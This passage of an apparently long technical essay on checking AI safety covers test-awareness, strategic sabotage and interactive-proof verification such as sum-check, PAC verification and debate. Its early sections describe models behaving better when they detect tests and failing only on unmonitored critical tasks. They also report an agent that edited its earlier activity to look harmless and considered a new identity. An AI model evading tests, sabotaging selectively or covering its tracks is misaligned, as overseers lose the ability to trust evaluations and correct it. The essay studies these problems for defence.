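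The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they did, so the result doesn't measure how often the audit would catch one that hides. Bloom's result is limited in the same way, because the planted behaviours were frequent and Bloom had a description of them. Success on planted behaviours indicates how well a search will do only on faults that are about as hard to find. ContextBench's passwords are a better model of a rare trigger, and the searches rarely succeeded on them.

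### When the model notices the test

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under the test distribution, but the rate in deployment may differ. If no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate is at most w times the test rate. A tester who has shown a test failure rate below 0.1% and knows that w is at most 5 can claim a deployment rate below 0.5%. If some inputs occur in deployment but never in the test, no such w exists.

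A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of deployment runs but never when it detects a test. If it detects 99% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.01% of test runs, and testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it detects every test, no number of test runs will reveal the problem.

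In Souly and colleagues' study, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 17.1% when it reasoned. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models often mentioned the possibility and then treated the situation as real, so a mention doesn't show that a model believed it was being tested. A model may also suspect a test without writing so. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

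Souly and colleagues tried to find out how models could tell the tests from real use. They reran real coding tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, in their simulated environment. When models were shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the environment was fairly convincing. But models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real coding work, often because the subject was so sensitive.

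This second kind of clue is less of a problem if sensitive tasks make models equally likely to suspect a test in deployment. A model that behaves well in the test because the task looks like a test would then behave well on the real task for the same reason. Nobody can check whether this holds for tasks that companies don't yet give to models.

Tests can also make misbehaviour more common than it is in ordinary use. AISI's hacking exercise had unusual conditions, so its 8.2% rate may be far higher than the rate for ordinary users. A clean result in an obvious test may instead understate the rate.

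### Failures placed on purpose

Statistical tests assume that failures happen by accident at some rate, but a model might choose where to fail. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the April study, warns that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when they are confident of success.

Suppose a company gives a model a million tasks, and in ten of them it could do serious damage without anyone noticing. A model that fails at random on one task in 100,000 will fail about ten times, with only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any critical task. A model that strategically sabotages the critical tasks can have the same failure rate but fail on all ten. A bound on the failure rate can't distinguish these two models, even though the second is far more dangerous.

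The tester could test only critical tasks. If the model sabotages every one of them, a single convincing test is enough to expose it. But if it sabotages them only when it thinks nobody can catch it, the test has to look unmonitored to the model. Even thousands of tests won't expose the model if it suspects in each one that the tester is watching.

Forecasting has the same weakness, because if the model never misbehaves where it might be caught, the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test contain no sign of what it does elsewhere. Searching through prompts is more promising in principle, because it can construct situations that no sample would contain. AISI considers it an important next step to develop methods that optimise for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. The ContextBench results suggest that this will be difficult without some idea of what kind of context triggers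 the misbehaviour.

There is little evidence about whether current models place their failures strategically. Souly and colleagues found no research sabotage, but that result fits both a model that never sabotages research and one that waits for a better opportunity. The agents in the July incident misbehaved openly enough to set off an alarm, which a careful saboteur would avoid in a test. But when somebody publicly challenged one agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. AISI can't yet say when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, so it's unclear how it would have behaved if it had been sure.

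## Checking a claim with the help of an untrusted prover

A tester who can't search for violations could leave the search to a stronger party, such as the model's developer or another AI system. The tester can easily confirm any violation the stronger party reports. If it reports none, the tester needs another way to check that claim, because the stronger party may be mistaken or lying.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* for such situations in the 1980s. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier*, which must run in polynomial time, that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, which may depend on coin flips, and then accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions:

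- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than a small probability, called the *soundness error*.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* compares the written proofs that define NP to proofs in a book, where the reader can't ask questions. In general, there seems to be no short written proof that violations are absent, but there is an interactive one. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Checking a fast program on every string of a given length takes only that much memory, since the computer can reuse the same memory for each string.

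### The sum-check protocol

Consider the formula "(x1 or x2) and not-x1 and not-x2". The property to certify is that no assignment satisfies it. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and turn the formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x1 or x2" becomes x1 + x2 − x1x2. This gives

g(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1)(1 − x2)

which is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. The number of violations is therefore g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1), and the prover claims that this sum is 0.

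The *sum-check protocol* confirms the claim without adding up the terms. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, here 101, so that the variables can take values other than 0 and 1.

1. The prover sends the polynomial s1(x1) = g(x1, 0) + g(x1, 1), which works out to x1 − x1². The verifier checks that s1(0) + s1(1) = 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes s1(5) = −20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20.
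3. The prover sends s2(x2) = g(5, x2), which is −20 + 36x2 − 16x2². The verifier checks that s2(0) + s2(1) = −20.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and computes s2(3) = −56. It then works out g(5, 3) from the formula, gets −56 again, and accepts.

Now suppose we drop "not-x2" from the formula. Setting x1 to false and x2 to true satisfies it, and the correct first polynomial is 1 − x1², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A prover who still claims a count of 0 has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 101 points, so the false polynomial almost certainly has a wrong value at the verifier's random point. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, where the same limit applies. The verifier accepts the false claim only if one of its two random numbers is a point where the false and correct polynomials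 agree, so the soundness error is at most 4/101.

For a polynomial in n variables with degree at most D in each, the protocol takes n rounds and has a soundness error of at most nD/p. The prime p must be larger than the number of possible violations, because a count of p would equal 0 modulo p. For 128 variables, degree 20 and a prime just above 2^128, the soundness error is below 10^−35. The verifier evaluates the formula once and does thousands of other arithmetic steps, instead of checking 3.4 × 10^38 assignments.

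The verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable, because a prover who knew the first would be 5 could send a false polynomial with the right value at 5. The proof of soundness is well tested, since *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in the proof-checking system Isabelle/HOL.

The search still has to happen somewhere. By any known general method, an honest prover needs exponential time to compute the polynomials.

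### Checking that a model is nearly the best

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a company that offers a model for a million dollars and reports 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the 80% with a few thousand labeled examples. It's harder to find out whether 80% is good, because that depends on how well the best available model would do.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines *PAC verification* for this problem. The verifier draws its own random examples, exchanges messages with the prover, and either outputs a function or rejects. If the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs a function whose error is within ε of the lowest error in a class H. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier outputs a worse function with probability at most δ. The verifier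 and the honest prover must both be efficient, but the guarantee against dishonest provers, called soundness, must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

If some function in the class is known to fit perfectly, the verifier only has to measure the proposed function's error. That takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large the class. In the agnostic case, the verifier also needs evidence that no function in the class does much better than the proposed one, which is a universal property.

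Such evidence would also help with fairness audits, because membership in a group that a classifier treats unfairly helps to predict its decisions. If the classifier accepts half of the population, a proof that neither membership nor non-membership in any group in the family predicts the decisions with more than 55% accuracy would certify that no group in the family has unfairness above 0.025.

For simple classes, the prover can supply this evidence as a *certificate of loss*. Suppose a filter flags every request whose risk score is at or above a threshold. The prover claims that 10% of all requests are unsafe but score below 0.4, and that another 10% are safe but score at least 0.6. A threshold below 0.4 wrongly flags all of those safe requests, and a threshold of 0.4 or higher misses all of those unsafe ones, so every threshold has an error of at least 10%. The verifier can check the two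 percentages with a modest sample.

### How many samples a prover can save

Verifying a single threshold takes as many examples as learning it, but verifying takes fewer examples than learning when a rule consists of d thresholds, each for a separate part of the range. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends d certificates, and the verifier tests all the claimed percentages together as one probability distribution.

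Testing whether data fit a stated distribution over k outcomes takes on the order of √k samples, because the tester can count repeats. If a million outcomes are equally likely, 5,000 draws contain about 12 matching pairs. If half of the outcomes never occur and the rest are equally likely, the same number of draws contains about 25. The tester can notice the difference without seeing most of the outcomes.

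This protocol guarantees only that the error is at most twice the lowest error in the class, plus ε. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) removed the factor of two for rules that answer "yes" on a union of d intervals. Their prover sends a simplified description of the whole data distribution, divided into about d/ε pieces. The verifier tests this description against its own examples and can then use it to find a nearly optimal rule.

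They also prove that the saving can never be much larger. For every class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must handle all distributions needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. The argument uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. If the labels are fair coin flips, every function has an error of one half. If each point's label is slightly biased towards 0 or 1, some function has an error of ½ − ε. The verifier has to use its own examples to distinguish these cases, since a dishonest prover can claim either one.

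For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Task | Order of growth | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning any class of this VC dimension | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Verifying a union of intervals | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Minimum for verifying any such class | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Honest prover, union of intervals | d²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The last figure is only an upper bound, but it suggests that easy verification may require a prover with far more data than a learner would need. A developer might have that much data about ordinary use, but probably not about rare failures.

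For some classes of functions, a prover barely reduces the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class from randomly chosen functions that each answer "no" on exactly half of the inputs. If the correct answer is always "yes", the best function is the one whose "no" inputs appear least often in the data. To confirm that a proposed function is nearly the best, the verifier has to learn so much about how common the inputs are that it needs about as many examples as a learner, whatever data the prover has.

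### Saving computing time

A union of intervals is easy to fit once the data are available, so the prover only reduces the amount of data the verifier needs. A prover can help far more when searching for a good fit is the hard part, as Goldwasser and colleagues show with functions that have a few large *Fourier coefficients*.

For a set T of positions in an n-bit string, the Fourier coefficient of a yes-or-no function f at T is the share of strings on which f agrees with the parity of the bits in T, minus the share on which it disagrees. If f agrees with that parity on 75% of strings, the coefficient is 0.5. The squares of the coefficients add to 1, so at most four coefficients can be that large. For many useful functions, including small decision trees, a few large coefficients are enough to predict the output well.

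Given a list of the large coefficients, a verifier can estimate each one from random examples. Finding the list from random examples alone is hard, because the task includes problems much like noisy parity. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the list quickly, but it needs labels for strings that it chooses. In the protocol, the prover can get these labels and the verifier has only random examples, so the verifier runs the algorithm and asks the prover for each label it needs.

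The algorithm uses the fact that flipping a bit changes a parity exactly when the parity includes that bit. For strings of 200 bits and coefficients of at least 0.5, the verifier starts with 17 strings and tries all 131,072 guesses for a parity's values on them. A correct guess also gives the parity's value on every sum of these strings. For each position, the verifier asks for f's labels on all these sums with that bit flipped and compares them with the parity's values on the original sums. Since f usually agrees with the parity, a majority vote over these comparisons shows whether the parity includes that position.

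A dishonest prover could hide a large coefficient by giving false labels. To prevent this, the verifier makes the 17 strings by flipping one secretly chosen position in 17 of its own labeled examples, and sends the prover random sums that generate the same set. The questions about the secret position then include those examples, and the prover can't tell which strings they are. A prover who lies about more than an eighth of the strings for some position has at least a 1 in 1,600 chance of being caught in each round, so the verifier runs thousands of rounds.

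For 95% confidence, the paper's formulas give about 118,000 random examples for the verifier in this search and 180 billion label requests for the prover. A learner with unlimited time would need only about 4,600 examples to estimate f's agreement with every parity to within 12.5 percentage points. The prover saves the verifier a great deal of time, but the verifier needs more examples than that learner would.

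The verifier can also refute the claim that some parity has a large coefficient, because if none of the listed parities has one, then almost certainly none of the 2^200 parities does. The company whose filter failed to train could use this to find out whether some parity fits its labels well. But the protocol assumes uniformly random strings, labels that never vary for the same string, and a prover who can get a label for any string. The last assumption might not hold for the company, since human reviewers may be unable to label combinations of features that no real request has.

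*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for more classes of Boolean functions. For neural networks, nobody knows how low an error the best network of a given size could reach, so Mutreja and Shafer also study a weaker guarantee, that the verified function is at most ε worse than the average result of a particular training algorithm.

Their protocol covers algorithms that use statistical queries, and it saves samples only if each batch of queries divides the population into few cells. A hundred overlapping yes-or-no queries can create 2^100 cells. In that case, the protocol's sample bound is far higher than the number of samples needed to answer the queries directly.

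### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to act as the prover for its own answers. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound. The model gives an answer, the verifier queries the model about it, and the user relies on the answer only if the verifier accepts.

Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. For 84 and 30, a model could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier only has to check that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

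A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs from a stated distribution. The verifier has soundness error s if, on every input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even when the model has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. A β-self-proving model is therefore correct with probability at least β − s on inputs from the stated distribution. Because soundness holds on every input, the bound s still applies if a model saves its wrong answers for critical tasks, although the model can still withhold a proof.

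Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates conversations in which the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own conversations and learns from the accepted ones. This second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. They tested the approach on a simple arithmetic task.

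They regard training language models on automatically checked rewards, now a common practice, as an implementation of their second method. The resulting models have the same guarantee only if the checker is sound. Unit tests usually aren't sound, because a faulty program can pass them all.

### Proofs about a network's computations

A developer may want to prove test results for a model while keeping its weights secret. As the prover, the developer only has to show that it ran a feasible computation correctly, which is much easier than ruling out violations. Jin (2024) presents a 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. The protocol covers computations that take few steps when done in parallel.

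Cryptographic versions guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power. In return, the proof can be a single short message that reveals nothing about the weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the committed model produced the reported outputs.

Such proofs take far more computation than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 3,000 clean tests would take one machine a month, and proving three million would take 85 years. Newer systems may be faster, but supporting a very low failure rate takes so many tests that any overhead per test adds up.

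The proof also doesn't show that the tests were any good. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company can prove it ran a training program correctly even if its data were skewed and the resulting model is poor.

### Prover-estimator debate

Many safety questions, such as whether a research plan is sound, have no formal verifier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge who couldn't settle the question alone. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one.

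Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to avoid this problem. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the two repeat this process until they reach a question that a person can judge. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't consistently show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to locate the faulty step.

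The guarantee depends on an assumption called *(ε, ρ)-stability*, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. Suppose a claim is true only if a thousand independent subclaims are all true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the claim has a probability of only 37%, so errors of a tenth of a percentage point per subclaim can change the conclusion. A claim that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is more stable, because it can still be well supported without a few of them.

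Universal properties seem to fit this assumption poorly. The claim "no input causes a violation" is false if even one input causes one, so splitting it into claims about different sets of inputs produces this kind of fragile argument. Claims about typical behaviour are more promising.

UK AISI lists several other gaps. Most practical arguments contain at least one unstable step, and the theorems assume everyone knows which steps are unstable. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof can be much weaker. The human judge may also make systematic errors that the prover can exploit.

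### Objections

A sound protocol proves only the statement that someone wrote down. The sum-check protocol needs a polynomial that counts violations, so it has the same specification problem as programs that verify a network from its weights. Using a person or a trained model as the verifier avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, while a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes.

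The prover must also be able to find the proof. Of the two programs described earlier, the first stores the hash of one bad string and the second stores random bits. By soundness, no prover can convince the verifier that the first program is free of violations. If a prover could convince the verifier that the second is free of violations in feasible time, the protocol would distinguish the two programs, which no known method can do. An interactive proof of the second program's safety therefore exists, but nobody knows how to carry out the prover's part in feasible time.

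A model that passes PAC verification can still have a rare trigger. The verifier can make the failure probability δ tiny by repeating the protocol, but repetition doesn't reduce ε, the amount by which the function may fall short of the best in its class. The sum-check protocol allows no such shortfall, and neither does a self-proving model's verifier, which checks each answer separately. But both require a task that people can define exactly.
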